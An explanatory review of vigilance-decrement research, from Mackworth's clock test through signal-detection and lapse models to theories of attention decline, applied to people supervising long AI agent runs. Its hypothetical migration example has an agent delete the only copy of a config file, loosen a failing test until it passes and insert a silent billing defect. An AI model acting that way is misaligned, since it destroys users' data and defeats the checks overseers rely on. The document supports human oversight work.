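# Vigilance decrement in people supervising long autonomous agent runs

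## What is the vigilance decrement, and what is there to watch in an agent run?

The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection, or the slowing of response, that occurs as a person keeps watching for infrequent events. Psychologists have reproduced it many times since the 1940s but still disagree about its cause. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) describe explaining it as one of the field's central problems. Research on it began with radar operators, and it is now also relevant to people who supervise AI agents, which may edit code or operate a browser for minutes or hours while a person stays nearby to notice mistakes.

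### The radar problem and Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, radar observers on long British air patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched a screen for small blips that indicated German U-boats. Any U-boat they missed remained free to attack Allied shipping. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter of the book *Workload Transition*, the observers had extensive training and every reason to try hard, but they still missed more blips the longer they sat at the screen.

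The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out what was going wrong. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) recounts that he began in 1943 by examining the operators' working conditions, then reproduced them in a laboratory. He also needed to determine how long a radar shift should last.

Mackworth's Clock Test was published in 1948. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes a 6-inch pointer, like the hand of a clock, that moved in a circle on a plain white surface, advancing one step every second. On rare occasions it jumped two steps at once, and the watcher had to report it. Some participants did this for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

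Later accounts differ on how often the double jumps came. Gizmodo's *How one man beat the Mackworth Clock* gives about 12 per half-hour, while Shalev gives 12 per 20 minutes. With the pointer moving once a second, double jumps were about 0.7% of all moves at the first rate and 1% at the second. Some online descriptions give 12 every 30 seconds, which is almost certainly a slip for 30 minutes, because the test depends on double jumps being rare and this rate would make them two in every five moves. If so, these descriptions lend some support to the half-hour figure.

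*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection fell by about 10 percent after only 30 minutes of the two-hour watch, then kept falling more gradually until the end. Shalev calls the same drop drastic. Even a 10 percent drop matters here because it came early, in healthy people doing an easy task. Noyes, in a short history of the subject, notes that the watchers also took longer to detect a double jump as the watch went on.

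Later experiments have found a curve of this shape in many different tasks. In a 1974 review cited in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, Teichner reported that the full decline occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it within the first 15. On especially demanding tasks, the decline can begin within the first few minutes. Someone on a two-hour watch therefore spends most of it after their performance has already declined.

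### Signals, events and the two kinds of error

In any task of this sort, an *event* is anything the watcher has to inspect, which for the clock means every move of the pointer. A *signal* is an event the watcher is supposed to notice, in this case the double jump. The *event rate* is the number of events per minute, whether or not they are signals, so the clock's event rate is 60. *Prevalence* is the share of events that are signals.

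A watcher scores a *hit* by reporting a signal that occurred, and gives a *false alarm* by reporting a double jump when the pointer made an ordinary step. The *hit rate* is the share of signals reported, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless events wrongly reported. The two rates have different denominators, which matters a great deal when signals are rare. Half an hour of the clock contains 12 signals and 1,788 ordinary steps, so a watcher with a false-alarm rate of just 1% would give about 18 false alarms, which is more than the number of signals.

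A hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since a person who pressed the button every second would catch every double jump. Psychologists use the two rates to calculate *sensitivity* (d'), which is how well the watcher tells signals from harmless events, and the *criterion* (c), which is how much evidence the watcher wants before reporting a signal.

Event rate and prevalence vary widely between experiments. *Pupillometry and the vigilance decrement* (Martin, Whittaker and Johnston, 2022) used a modern task similar to the clock test. For 30 minutes, 28 students watched four striped patches rotate together at 120 ticks a minute. Six times a minute, one patch briefly fell out of step, and the students pressed the space bar when they saw it. The event rate was twice that of the clock test and the prevalence was roughly seven times as high, yet performance still declined with time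 on the task.

Event rate has the more surprising effects of the two quantities. When harmless events come faster, people detect fewer signals, detect them more slowly, and tend to show a steeper decrement, even though harmless events require no response. The loss of detection remains when experimenters adjust the number of signals to keep prevalence the same. Irregular timing also hurts performance, because watchers can rest briefly between events that arrive on a fixed beat but not between events that arrive unpredictably.

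### What an agent does, and what its log contains

An agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by using tools such as a terminal or a browser. It works in a loop. A language model, a program that generates text and code, receives the task and produces an action, such as a command to run tests. The surrounding software runs the command and returns the output to the model, which produces the next action. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message instead of another action, or when a person stops it.

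Suppose a developer asks an agent to move her company's billing code from one date-handling library to another. This job, called a migration, touches about 200 files and takes the agent two hours. A *run* is one stretch of agent work without human input, and a *session* is the developer's whole sitting with the agent. Her session contains one run if she gives no input during the two hours, and two if she answers a question from the agent after 40 minutes.

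What she has in front of her is a log, a column of text that grows as the agent works. It contains:

- short notes, generated by the model, about what it will do next
- the commands themselves and whatever they printed
- edits to files, usually as a list of lines removed and lines added
- test results, and at the end a summary of the work

The agent's notes and summary are the easiest parts of a run to read, but they are the weakest evidence of what it did. When the agent writes in the log that all tests pass, that sentence is generated text and may be wrong, so the supervisor needs to check the printed test output.

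Suppose the agent takes four actions a minute, or 480 in all, and three of them are bad. Early on, it deletes a folder holding the only copy of a configuration file. Later, when a test fails, it loosens the test until it passes. Midway through the run, it changes how the code handles midnight, so that invoices issued late on the last day of a month are counted in the next month. No test covers that case. An error like this third one, which passes the visible checks and gives no one a reason to look closer, is a *silent defect*.

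With these invented figures, the migration compares with the two laboratory tasks as follows.

| Task | Events per minute | Signals | Prevalence | Length of watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackworth's clock | 60 | about 12 per half-hour | 0.7% | up to 2 hours |
| Martin and colleagues' rotating patches | 120 | 6 per minute | 5% | 30 minutes |
| The migration | 4 | 3 in two hours | 0.6% | 2 hours |

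Signals look about as rare in the migration as in the clock task. The two jobs differ in most other ways, and some of the differences help the developer. Events in the migration come slowly, at four a minute. A log entry also stays on the screen for a while, whereas a double jump is over at once. People miss brief signals more often than lasting ones, although extra duration stops helping at about four seconds.

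Other differences make her task harder. Mackworth's watchers knew exactly what a signal looked like, but the developer does not know what form the next error will take, or whether there will be one. Her events come in bursts and pauses, and they are hard to count because one command may print a single word and the next may rewrite fifty files. The midnight error might not be visible in any single event, because it could come from two edits half an hour apart that are each harmless alone.

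It is unclear how this complexity affects the decrement. In a 1963 study, Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, and their detection declined from the first signal onward. In the same decade, Adams and his associates used far more complicated tasks, with 6 to 36 possible signal sources, and found little or no decrement over several hours. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews both lines of work and leaves the conflict unresolved. Because a decrement is a change over time, people can monitor poorly without showing one. Adams's participants missed signals throughout, at a fairly steady rate.

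Vigilance is also harder to measure in an agent run. Mackworth knew when every double jump would occur, so he could score each watcher exactly. Nobody has a list of the errors in a real migration, so the developer can count the errors she caught but not the ones she missed, and she cannot work out her hit rate.

### Three points at which a person can catch an error

The earliest is the *permission prompt*, a request that the user allow or refuse one agent action before it happens. The software displays the command and waits for her answer. She can prevent the deletion of the folder only at this point, because a delete command finishes long before anyone could read it in the log and react. The prompt also relieves her of the hardest part of a vigil, which is noticing that there is something to inspect, but she still has to judge the command. If the software prompts her sixty times in two hours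 and one of the commands is dangerous, the prompts themselves become a series of events to watch, in which the prevalence of dangerous commands is a little under 2%.

*Real-time monitoring* means watching the agent's actions while it works, ready to stop it. Of the three, it is closest to Mackworth's clock, because it is long, mostly uneventful, and depends on a person who keeps looking when nothing prompts them to. It helps most with mistakes that unfold slowly. If she sees the agent loosen one test, she can stop the run before it loosens ten others and builds on them for another hour. Slow responses matter here as well as misses, since each minute of delay adds four more actions to undo.

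*Post hoc review* is inspection of the finished work. The developer can read at her own pace, go back, and run the code herself. This is her best chance to catch the midnight error, because she can compare all the date-handling edits side by side. But review comes after the agent has acted. She can easily reverse an edit to a file, but not an invoice that has gone out to a customer. Reviewing two hundred edited files can also require sustained vigilance. Shalev gives the example of proofreading, where a spelling mistake is easy to spot in a single sentence but harder to spot in a long text.

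One of these checks can catch what another misses, but a silent defect can get past all of them. The command that introduces it looks routine in a prompt, the edit passes its tests as it scrolls by, and the finished code runs.

### A decrement, a bad night, or nobody watching

Suppose the loosened test appeared in the log after an hour and 35 minutes, and the developer missed it. The vigilance decrement might not be the cause, even though it is the natural explanation.

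A vigilance decrement is a decline from a person's own earlier performance. A supervisor who misses an edit at minute 95 shows one only if she was watching and would have been more likely to catch the same edit at the start of the session.

If she instead slept only four hours the night before, she was probably worse at watching from the first minute. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish arousal, the body's general state of being awake and ready to react, from vigilance, which is attention directed at a particular thing over time. Low arousal makes vigilance worse, and monitoring goes especially badly after disrupted sleep, so the two problems often occur together. But people who aren't tired can also show a decrement. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after a half-hour break, which would not make up for a lost night's sleep.

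Or she may have started the agent, switched to her email and never looked at the log. In that case her detection did not decline, because it was zero throughout, and neither better rest nor a shorter watch would have helped.

The last case can be hard to tell from a true decrement. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, point out that a person on a long watch may look away, daydream or doze, and will then produce neither hits nor false alarms. In the data, this is hard to distinguish from a watcher who is still looking but has become both less able to see signals and less willing to report them. Lapses of attention that build up during a watch are therefore one candidate explanation of the decrement, but a person who never started watching is a separate problem.

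An overall hit rate doesn't show which of these happened. Suppose somebody planted errors evenly through the two hours and the developer caught 60% of them. Her hit rate might have fallen from 80% to 40%, or it might have stayed at 60% throughout because she was short of sleep. Or she might have caught every error for the first 72 minutes and then closed the window. To tell these apart, we need a record of when each error appeared and whether she was looking at the log at the time.

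## Do watchers lose the ability to see signals, or become less willing to report them?

A watcher who reports fewer signals late in a watch may have lost sensitivity or adopted a stricter criterion. Either change lowers the hit rate, so a falling hit rate can't show which one occurred.

According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent drew this distinction at a symposium in 1961. Researchers now agree that watchers often become less willing to report signals, but they have disagreed since then about whether watchers also become less able to see them.

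### Sensitivity and criterion in numbers

Broadbent was explaining signal detection theory, which assumes that every event gives the watcher some amount of evidence that it is a signal. On Mackworth's clock, the evidence might be how far the pointer seemed to move. Perception is imprecise, so an ordinary step occasionally looks long and a double jump occasionally looks short. Over many events, the evidence from ordinary steps forms a bell curve, and the evidence from double jumps forms a second, overlapping bell curve centered higher on the same scale. The watcher settles on a cutoff and reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds it.

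Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A watcher with a c of zero leans towards neither answer, while one with a positive c leans towards staying silent, which psychologists call a conservative criterion.

Nobody can observe the two curves directly, but the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F are enough to calculate both quantities, provided the curves are normal and equally wide:

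d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z takes a proportion and gives the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has that proportion of the area to its left. Half the area lies to the left of 0, so z(50%) is 0. Similarly, z(10%) is −1.28 and z(80%) is 0.84.

Suppose a watcher begins by reporting 80% of signals (hits) and 10% of harmless events (false alarms). Since 10% of the curve for harmless events lies above her cutoff, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above that curve's peak. Since 80% of the signal curve lies above the cutoff, it is also 0.84 standard deviations below the signal curve's peak. Her d′, the distance between the two peaks, is therefore 2.12. By the end of the watch her hit rate has fallen to 60%, and interpreting that drop requires knowing her false alarm rate.

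| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| End, if false alarms stay the same | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
| End, if false alarms fall too | 60% | about 3% | 2.12 | 0.81 |

If her false alarms stay at 10%, she has lost some of her ability to tell signals from harmless events. If they fall to about 3%, her d′ is unchanged and only her cutoff has moved. The criterion c rises in both cases. When false alarms stay at 10%, it rises even though the cutoff has not moved relative to harmless events, because the signal peak has moved closer to them and lowered the midpoint from which c is measured. A rise in c is therefore clear evidence of reluctance only if d′ has held steady.

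The right remedy depends on which change has occurred. A watcher who has only become reluctant can get back to 80% hits by reporting doubtful events again, and her false-alarm rate will return to 10%. Her employer could encourage this by penalizing false alarms less. If her d′ has fallen to 1.53, the same approach works badly, because reaching 80% hits would raise her false-alarm rate to about 24%. On Mackworth's clock, which makes 1,788 ordinary steps per half-hour, that would mean about 436 false alarms instead of 179. She needs something that makes signals easier to tell from ordinary steps, such as a clearer display.

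### Fast events and remembered standards

The first researchers to apply these formulas to vigilance disagreed. In 1963, Broadbent and Margaret Gregory reported a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity. That same year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor reported a fall in d′ among people watching for brief pauses in a smoothly moving clock hand. Neither result was conclusive. Klein and Feltmate point out that hits did not decline in Broadbent and Gregory's 1963 experiment, so there was no decrement to explain. The falls in d′ came largely from one pair of researchers using one kind of clock. A 1970 review by Swets and Kristofferson listed more than ten studies in which d′ held steady.

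Jane Mackworth found a clue to the disagreement. When she asked people to spot occasional brighter flashes, d′ fell if the flashes came quickly but not if they came slowly. In 1977 Parasuraman and Davies built this into a taxonomy, a scheme that sorts vigilance tasks by four features:

- the event rate
- the sense involved, such as sight or hearing
- the number of sources to watch
- whether the comparison is simultaneous or successive

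In a *simultaneous* task, the watcher can see everything she needs at once, as when she judges whether one of two lights is dimmer than the other. In a *successive* task, she compares each event with a standard in her memory, as when she judges whether both lights are dimmer than usual. Parasuraman and Davies found losses of sensitivity only in successive tasks with a high event rate. They set the threshold for a high rate at 24 events a minute, six times the pace of the log in the migration example.

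Parasuraman tested the rule in *Memory load and event rate control sensitivity decrements in sustained attention* (1979). Participants listened to sounds for three 15-minute blocks, at either 15 or 30 sounds a minute. In the simultaneous version, each sound was a burst of noise, and a signal was a burst with a tone hidden in it. In the successive version, each sound was a tone, and a signal was a slightly louder one, so listeners had to remember the usual loudness. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice at the fast rate, so they made up the same share of sounds in both. Hits and false alarms declined in all four conditions, but d′ declined only in the successive version at the fast rate.

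Hearing a tone in noise may differ from judging loudness in more than its demand on memory, so Parasuraman ran a second experiment with pairs of flashing lights. Some participants watched for both lights dimming together, some for one light dimming, and some for a small circle inside one of the lights. Hits fell in all three groups, but d′ fell only in the group watching for both lights to dim, who again had to remember the usual brightness.

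In the studies that Parasuraman reviewed, fast successive tasks sometimes reduced watchers' sensitivity to signals, but not always. Watchers shifted towards a stricter criterion, becoming less willing to report a signal, in all the types of task.

### The 1995 meta-analysis

In 1995, See and colleagues combined 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992, covering 138 experimental conditions. For each condition, they divided the change in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last by a measure of how much the scores varied. They also distinguished *sensory* signals, such as a change in brightness, from *cognitive* signals, which involve letters, digits or other symbols.

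The average loss was 0.71 of these units, and most conditions showed a loss. The table gives the average for each type of task, with the number of conditions in brackets. The entries, as Klein and Feltmate reprint them, cover 136 of the 138 conditions.

| Comparison | Event rate | Sensory signals | Cognitive signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | Low | 0.91 (7) | 0.00 (1) |
| Simultaneous | High | 0.74 (30) | 0.47 (30) |
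| Successive | Low | 0.38 (15) | 0.78 (3) |
| Successive | High | 0.72 (45) | 0.76 (5) |

The largest average loss is in slow, simultaneous, sensory tasks, although it is based on only seven conditions. Under Parasuraman's rule, only the bottom row should show a loss. A regression analysis supported part of the rule. In successive tasks with sensory signals, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest event rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. In simultaneous tasks with cognitive signals, it rose to about 0.5. In the other two combinations, faster events went with slightly smaller losses. See and colleagues concluded that watchers lose sensitivity in many more situations than researchers had thought.

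However, a meta-analysis cannot remove a bias that its studies share. If the usual way of calculating sensitivity tends to show losses that did not occur, averaging 138 conditions will reduce the random error but not this bias.

### When false alarms are close to zero

Thomson, Besner and Smilek objected in *A Critical Examination of the Evidence for Sensitivity Loss in Modern Vigilance Tasks* (2016) that a stricter criterion can look like a loss of sensitivity. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms. But many vigilance tasks are so easy that watchers give almost no false alarms to begin with, so the false-alarm rate can barely fall. Only the hit rate drops, and the formula then gives a lower value for sensitivity.

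A watcher's hit rate might fall from 80% to 60% only because her criterion has become stricter. If her true false-alarm rate starts at 1%, it must fall to about 0.2% for d′ to stay constant. In a block with 90 harmless events, the expected number of false alarms then falls from 0.9 to 0.16, and many such watchers will give none in either block. d′ can't be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, because z(0) is minus infinity, so researchers often substitute a small number such as half a false alarm. Both blocks then get the same false-alarm rate, and the calculated d′ falls by 0.59 even though the true d′ has not changed.

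To test the idea, Thomson and his co-authors needed a task with more false alarms. They had people watch a stream of words online for about 12 minutes and respond to the names of four-legged animals, such as "cougar" or "llama". In each block of 100 words, ten were signals. For one group, the other 90 were all ordinary nouns, such as "apple". For another group, ten of those 90 were lures, which were animals that don't have four legs, such as "lobster". Both groups seemed to lose sensitivity when the researchers counted all responses. But when they compared signals only with lures, which people did mistake for signals, the loss of sensitivity disappeared and the shift towards a stricter criterion remained.

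Fraulini, Hancock and colleagues (2017) replied in *A Critical Examination of the Research and Theoretical Underpinnings* that adding lures created three bell curves (objects, lures and signals) instead of two. This allows two cutoffs and three sensitivities, and comparing signals with lures measures only one of those sensitivities. They also objected that people did the task wherever they liked, with no control over distractions, and that results from a short word task may not apply to the sensory tasks in most of the literature.

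Their most technical point was that near-zero false alarms distort the criterion as well as d′. This is correct in the example above, where c rises by 0.59 but the calculated rise is only half that. But if neither measure is reliable when false alarms are rare, the older studies that used them can't establish a loss of sensitivity either. Parasuraman's experiment with sounds is less affected by this problem than most, because his listeners rated their confidence after every sound, which gave him more data than a handful of false alarms.

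The same five researchers then ran the word task themselves in *Can Vigilance Tasks Be Administered Online?* (Claypoole, Neigel and colleagues, 2018), testing 130 students in a laboratory without watches and with their phones switched off. Hits fell over time, particularly in the group with lures, and responding became more conservative. But false alarms fell so much that sensitivity rose, both on d′ and on A′, a common alternative that supposedly needs fewer assumptions. In the original online data, A′ had fallen. Claypoole and colleagues warn that conclusions about vigilance can depend on which index a researcher picks. The result is notable because critics of Thomson's argument repeated his experiment under stricter conditions and found no loss of sensitivity, though a 12-minute word task can't show that people never lose it.

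### Lapses and psychometric curves

Both sides had assumed that the watcher was paying attention. Suppose instead that our watcher, with her 80% hit rate and 10% false alarm rate, starts daydreaming through a quarter of all events and reports nothing while she does. Her hit rate falls to 60% and her false alarm rate to 7.5%. Her calculated d′ therefore falls from 2.12 to 1.69, and her c rises from 0.22 to 0.59. She appears less sensitive and more reluctant to report signals, even though she performs exactly as before whenever she is paying attention.

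More careful arithmetic can't fix this. Gyles, Yamani and McCarley explain in *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task* that hits and false alarms provide only two numbers. A model that includes lapses has four unknowns: sensitivity, the cutoff, the lapse rate, and how often the person guesses "signal" during a lapse.

The solution is to use signals of many different strengths and plot how often people report one at each strength. The result is usually an S-shaped line called a *psychometric curve*. With x for the strength of the stimulus, one can write the chance of a report as

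P(report) = (1 − λ) · Φ((x − k)/σ) + λg

Here λ is the lapse rate and g is the chance of guessing "signal" during a lapse. The cutoff is k, and σ is the amount of noise in the person's judgement. Φ is the reverse of z: it turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. Each kind of change alters the curve differently:

- A stricter cutoff shifts the whole curve sideways, so that people need a stronger stimulus before they report it.
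- A loss of sensitivity makes the curve less steep.
- More lapses lower its top, because a person who isn't attending misses even unmistakable signals.
- Fewer "signal" guesses lower its bottom end, where there is nothing to report.

In *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared the psychometric curves of 99 young adults in the first and last blocks of a visual task. They found evidence of a stricter cutoff for reporting signals, more lapses and some loss of sensitivity. These findings seemed to partly support each explanation.

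Later studies have mostly supported changes in the cutoff for reporting a signal, along with lapses, as explanations for the decrement. Román-Caballero, Martín-Arévalo and Lupiáñez (2023), in *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate as General Mechanisms*, reanalysed data from 553 people who watched for an arrow slightly out of its usual place. The original analysis of that task found a highly significant decline in A′, a measure of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate report that when the researchers fitted curves to the data, they found evidence for lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. In an online task, Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, found decisive evidence for a stricter cutoff, more lapses and fewer "signal" guesses, but no strong evidence for or against a change in sensitivity. A preregistered replication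 by Inman, Sato and colleagues (2023), *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again*, also attributed most of the decrement to the cutoff and lapses.

These tasks mostly involve judging positions and distances on a screen. Gyles and colleagues wanted a task that depends on thinking rather than eyesight, so they showed people columns of three-digit readings, each column for a second and a half. People judged whether the readings came from a source with a normal or an abnormal average. Over time, they lapsed more often and guessed "signal" less often. But they also got slightly better at estimating the average, which partly offset these changes, so performance declined little overall.

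Lapses of attention need their own remedy. Asking watchers to report doubtful events doesn't help them catch events they never looked at, and a clearer display doesn't help if they are thinking about something else. Why their attention drifts is a separate question, with competing theories based on exhaustion, motivation and mind wandering.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Some recent experiments still report large losses of sensitivity. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, when people worked for 18 minutes without feedback, their d′ fell by 1.09 standard deviations, which is large by the usual standards of psychology. But the experiment measured sensitivity with ordinary d′, which lapses alone can lower.

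The alternative sensitivity measure A′ is no more reliable. Klein and Feltmate describe simulations in which A′ falls whenever the criterion moves away from neutral, even though true sensitivity stays the same. In their own experiment, A′ fell from 0.905 to 0.886, and a shift in criterion could plausibly explain a decline that small.

Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, propose keeping the classic formulas and designing tasks that produce enough false alarms to use them. They favour a task in which people watch a stream of pictures and respond when one stays on screen slightly longer than the rest. Performance drops within about three minutes, so researchers can produce the decrement several times in one session and collect more errors. In a 2026 conference poster, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and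 colleagues reported that the criterion rose over time while d′ did not change.

Klein and Feltmate concluded in late 2025 that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact, but that it is unwarranted to reject such losses in every situation. They want researchers to redo the older work on types of task with methods that avoid the artefact.

McCarley, Gyles and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement*, set out to create conditions in which sensitivity should fall. Their 356 participants saw pairs of small marks in flickering visual noise, 40 times a minute, and had to report when the gap between the marks exceeded a set size. Parasuraman's rule predicts a loss of sensitivity here, because the pace was well above his threshold of 24 events a minute and people apparently had to judge each gap against a size they remembered. Participants' cutoff for reporting a signal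 became stricter, they lapsed more often and they guessed "signal" less often, but the comparison of models gave decisive evidence against a loss of sensitivity. The researchers also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported a decline in sensitivity, and concluded that the apparent decline came from fitting the wrong model.

This is the strongest single result in the dispute, and it makes a general loss of sensitivity hard to defend. Hemmerich and colleagues likewise conclude that only the stricter criterion and lapses have held up in the studies that followed the 2021 experiment. The result doesn't rule out a loss of sensitivity on some tasks, though. McCarley, Yamani and their collaborators have produced much of the evidence from psychometric curves, and they have tested only a few of the many tasks in the 1995 meta-analysis. Lupiáñez and colleagues (September 2026) see the field moving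 from the classic formulas towards psychometric curves, but they don't say the argument is settled.

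## Why does attention decline over a long watch?

Watchers lapse more often and become less willing to report signals as time passes. Psychologists have proposed five main explanations for these changes. The explanations differ on whether the watcher is under-stimulated, worn out, or attending to something else.

### Falling arousal

The oldest explanation is that a monotonous watch makes people drowsy. Norman Mackworth found in 1950 that amphetamine, a stimulant, reduced the decrement, as one would expect if drowsiness caused it.

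More recent studies estimate arousal from pupil size, which tracks activity in the locus coeruleus. This small region of the brainstem supplies most of the cortex with noradrenaline. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) describes an experiment in which people monitored a simulated car that steered and controlled its own speed. Their pupils shrank as the drive went on, they generally reacted more slowly to unusual sounds, and by the end they reported more mind-wandering.

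Heart rate and skin conductance fit less well, because they don't reliably track how well people keep watch. Arousal may also matter more for some tasks than others. Hemmerich and colleagues separate *arousal vigilance*, which is staying quick to respond to something that always needs a response, from *executive vigilance*, which is deciding whether each event is a signal. In one study they cite, caffeine improved arousal vigilance, while moderate exercise reduced the decline in executive vigilance. If a single level of arousal controlled both, the two treatments should have had more similar effects.

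### Depleted resources

Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that watching is hard, whereas the arousal account assumes it is easy. They proposed that judging each event uses up part of a limited supply of mental resources. A watch gives people no chance to replenish it, so they process later events less.

People report feeling less engaged and more distressed after a watch, and these changes are larger when the task is harder. They also rate the mental workload as high, which Grier and colleagues (2003) took as evidence for depleted resources rather than falling arousal. Warm and his co-authors cite these reports in their case for depleted resources, along with ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain, which changes as performance declines.

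The ratings show that watching takes effort, but not that the capacity for effort runs out. Forcing yourself to pay attention to something can be tiring just because it is dull.

The larger difficulty is that decades of research have produced no agreed definition of the resource, as Chong and Baldwin point out. The brain uses almost the same amount of energy during a task as at rest, and a task changes local blood flow by 5% at most. Blood flow also measures how much oxygen arrives, not how much the brain consumes. Chong and Baldwin suggest that fatigue comes instead from connections between neurons that strengthen during waking hours and return to normal during sleep. But this can't easily explain why Mackworth's watchers recovered in half an hour without sleep.

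Helton and Russell (2015) defend a narrower version of the theory, in which a watch depletes specific executive processes instead of a general reserve of willpower. This version avoids some criticisms of willpower research, but it still needs an independent measure of those processes.

### Mindless responding

In 1997 Ian Robertson, Tom Manly and their colleagues proposed that attention lapses because the task demands too little of people. Monotony, they argued, lets the mental system that supervises behavior disengage, so people continue the task without really attending to it. In their Sustained Attention to Response Task, digits appear one at a time, and the person presses a key for every digit except 3. Pressing soon becomes a habit, and people often press at a 3 before they can stop themselves.

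Errors typically increase over the session, and so do reports of thinking about something else (Martínez-Pérez, Andreu and colleagues, 2023, *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*). But a person who presses very quickly may also make errors on this task by recognizing the 3 too late, even while paying full attention. People asked to emphasize either speed or accuracy could improve one but not both, which suggests that the task partly measures how people trade speed against accuracy.

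Better evidence for underload comes from *Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur*, which compared frequent and rare targets in the same monitoring task. Each block lasted 110 seconds and contained either 16 targets or two. People missed 29% of frequent targets in the first block and about 17% later, while misses of rare targets rose from 40% to 76% by the final block. The exact percentages for rare targets are unreliable because there were only two per block, but misses clearly moved in opposite directions in the two conditions.

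The people who had to respond more often got better, which depletion alone doesn't predict. The result doesn't establish mindlessness as the cause either, because rare targets also encourage a stricter criterion for reporting them, and a person who expects almost nothing to happen has good reason to think about something else.

### Attention that drifts to other thoughts

According to McGarry, Neilson and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*, mind-wandering theory has replaced the mindlessness account. It holds that attention moves from the task to the person's own thoughts. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2015), in *A Resource-Control Account of Sustained Attention*, developed this into a theory meant to explain the evidence for both overload and underload. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*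 sets out its claims, which amount to the following:

- The task and the person's own thoughts share a limited amount of attention, which does not shrink during the watch.
- The mind's default is to follow its own thoughts, so they constantly pull attention away from the task.
- Executive control, the ability to keep to a goal despite distractions, holds attention on the task.
- This control weakens with time, and more attention goes to other thoughts.
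- Performance suffers only when the attention left over is less than the task needs.

Suppose a task needs 60% of a watcher's attention. She can spend 20% on planning dinner without missing anything, but she starts to miss signals when dinner takes up 50%. A task that needed 90% would suffer much sooner, so the theory can explain why harder tasks sometimes show steeper declines without assuming that any mental resource has run out. The theory also fits the observation in *On the Clock* (Seli et al., 2018) that people's minds wander less during difficult tasks.

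The most direct test is *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022), which found that executive control and vigilance both declined during the task. People whose executive control fell more also tended to lose more vigilance, but Hemmerich and colleagues describe the correlation as relatively small. They also cite a study in which executive control did not decline.

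The theory's weakest point is its account of why control fades. Thomson and his co-authors suggest that people adopt less effortful strategies as they learn how unlikely a signal is. Hemmerich and colleagues find this somewhat abstract, and it does not explain how people decide the effort is no longer worthwhile.

### Effort that moves to something more worthwhile

Kurzban and colleagues proposed an explanation in 2013, the opportunity-cost model. While a person watches a display, she can't use the same mental capacity to solve a problem, talk to a friend or plan her evening. Her mind keeps comparing the value of watching with that of these alternatives, mostly without her noticing. As the watch continues and little happens, the alternatives look better and her effort shifts towards them.

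If this is right, paying people for good performance should help them keep watching. Chong and Baldwin cite an experiment in which people with performance-based rewards did better and stayed engaged for longer. Their pupils were also larger before each trial, which suggests greater engagement. Control over the task may also matter. Hemmerich and colleagues report that people do better when they set the pace themselves. They also discuss Peter Hancock's argument that the decrement arises because somebody else imposes the watch.

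However, in another study that they cite, rewards improved performance only briefly. The model could account for this if the reward had lost its value, but that explanation would fit almost any result. To test the model properly, researchers need to measure how much people value the task and its alternatives separately from how well they perform.

### What rest, difficulty, interest and reward show

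The five accounts make partly different predictions. Some of the entries below, especially those on rest, are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

| Account | Rest | A harder task | A more interesting task | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling arousal | Helps if it wakes the watcher up | Helps up to a point | Reduces the decline | Reduces the decline if it is exciting |
| Depleted resources | Restores performance | Steepens the decline | May raise performance, but the decline remains | May raise performance, but the decline remains |
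| Mindless responding | Helps by interrupting the routine | Helps if it prevents habitual responses | Reduces the decline | Reduces the decline |
| Resource control | Helps if it restores control | Steepens the decline once little attention is spare | Reduces the decline | Reduces the decline |
| Opportunity cost | Helps if the watcher can do what she was missing | Steepens the decline unless the extra effort pays | Reduces the decline | Reduces the decline while it is valuable enough |

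The benefit of rest does little to distinguish between the accounts, because all of them can explain it. Results for difficulty are mixed, apparently because a harder task can be more tiring or more engaging. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies in which signals that were harder to see steepened the decline, but also one in which people did better when the signals varied more in appearance.

Studies of interest and reward distinguish the accounts better. If depletion causes the decline, a watcher offered money might try harder and do better throughout, but she should still get worse at about the same rate. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports that the prospect of money can reduce the decline itself. Lupiáñez and colleagues describe two recent studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced the fall in performance and the rise in mind-wandering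 and switching to other media. One of these, Schwartzman and colleagues' *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* (2025), found that off-task thoughts became more frequent as performance fell, even over short periods.

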